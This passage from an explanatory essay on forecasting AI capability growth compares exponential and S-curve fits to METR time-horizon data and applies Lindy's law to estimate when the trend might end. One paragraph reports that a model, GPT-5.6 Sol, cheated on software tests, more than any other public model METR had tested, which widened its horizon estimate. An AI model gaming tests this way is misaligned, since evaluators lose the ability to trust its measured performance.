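If today's level is far below the ceiling L, the S-curve reaches a target K below L later than an exponential would, by log₂(1/(1 − K/L)) doubling times. The delay is one doubling time for a target at half the ceiling and 3.3 for a target at 90% of it. If the target is above the ceiling, capability never reaches it. Uncertainty about the ceiling therefore affects a forecast mostly through the chance that the ceiling is below the target, which acts like the stall probability p.

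This chance increases with the distance to the target. Suppose a forecaster considers every ceiling from today's level to 30 doublings above it equally likely. The next table combines this assumption with the same lognormal doubling time and leaves out the small delay near the ceiling.

| Doublings to the target | Chance that the ceiling is below the target | Median wait with no ceiling (months) | Median wait with an uncertain ceiling (months) |
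|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 24 | 27 |
| 10 | 33% | 47 | 66 |
| 14 | 47% | 66 | 143 |
| 15 | 50% | 71 | none |

The possible ceiling adds three months to the forecast for the nearest target but more than six years for a target 14 doublings away. Lifland's original target in *AI 2027*, about 16 doublings away, would have no median date.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit an S-curve as well as an exponential. They used the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their S-curve has its turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper, whereas METR had said that an S-curve fitted to its data would have one far in the future.

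An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's turning point, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve passes close to the recent models and was lower at its turning point than when GPT-5 came out, so its ceiling must be below about five hours.

Later models soon passed the ceiling. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date. After correcting its fitting procedure in March, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours according to Understanding AI. For Mythos Preview, even the low end of the interval, 8.5 hours, is well above the ceiling. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was between 11.3 and more than 270 hours. The range is so wide because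 the estimate depends heavily on how evaluators count the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. By November, according to Faisal, the best models could do tasks that take people about a working week.

The curve's early turning point came largely from how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a line to its logarithm. Measured in minutes, a 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes, while a factor-of-two error in GPT-4's four-minute horizon is only two to four minutes. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine the curve. Their horizons had been rising by roughly equal numbers of minutes, which looks like the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. At a turning point, however, the proportional growth rate should be half its original value, and METR's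 data showed that recent growth was faster than the long-run trend.

In a more detailed proposed model, a system's capability is the product of its basic abilities and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. Overall growth can look exponential for years if reasoning improves quickly while basic abilities level off, but it eventually stops unless another breakthrough sustains it. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning.

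This model stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Both forecasts were too low even before they diverged, because growth had already become much faster than the long-run trend. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is also no evidence of the predicted plateau. The trend may be different for real work. Naam estimates that AI completes, with 80% success, tasks of only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and the OpenAI figure has been growing slowly.

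Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile extrapolations of exponential growth are. They did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has the same aim but a firmer subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### When a trend of unknown cause might end

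In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used the Pennsylvania paper as his leading example of a plateau predicted too soon. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that no exponential lasts forever but argues that this is little help in predicting when one will end. For instance, forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and United Nations forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise. Alexander chose these cases because the predictions failed, so they do not show how often such predictions fail. He also describes a trend that did end, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

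Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it, as an epidemiologist does by estimating how many people are still susceptible to a disease. Whitfill and colleagues try to do this by linking a slowdown to a planned change in spending. When forecasters lack this understanding, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted.

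The law follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is a/(a + t). Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It then has a 22% chance of ending within two years, and its remaining life has a median of seven years and an infinite mean.

Lindy's law can supply the stall probability for a forecast. For the target ten doublings away, with the same lognormal doubling time and a complete stop when the trend ends, the chance of ever reaching the target is 63%, and the median wait rises from 47 months to about 65. The simple formula for p would give 71 months, but it assumes that a stall is equally likely whether growth is fast or slow. Under Lindy's law, a stall before the target is more likely when growth is slow, because the trend has to last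 longer to get there. For a target 20 doublings away, the chance of ever reaching it falls to 47%, which is below half, so there is no median wait.

The chance that the trend ends within two years depends on when it began. Astral Codex Ten also mentions 2017, the date it gives for OpenAI's first GPT model, and starting there would lower the chance to about 18%. Counting only the faster growth since the start of 2024 would raise it to about 45%. But if that faster growth ended, the doubling time might only return to seven months, which would delay reaching the target but not prevent it.
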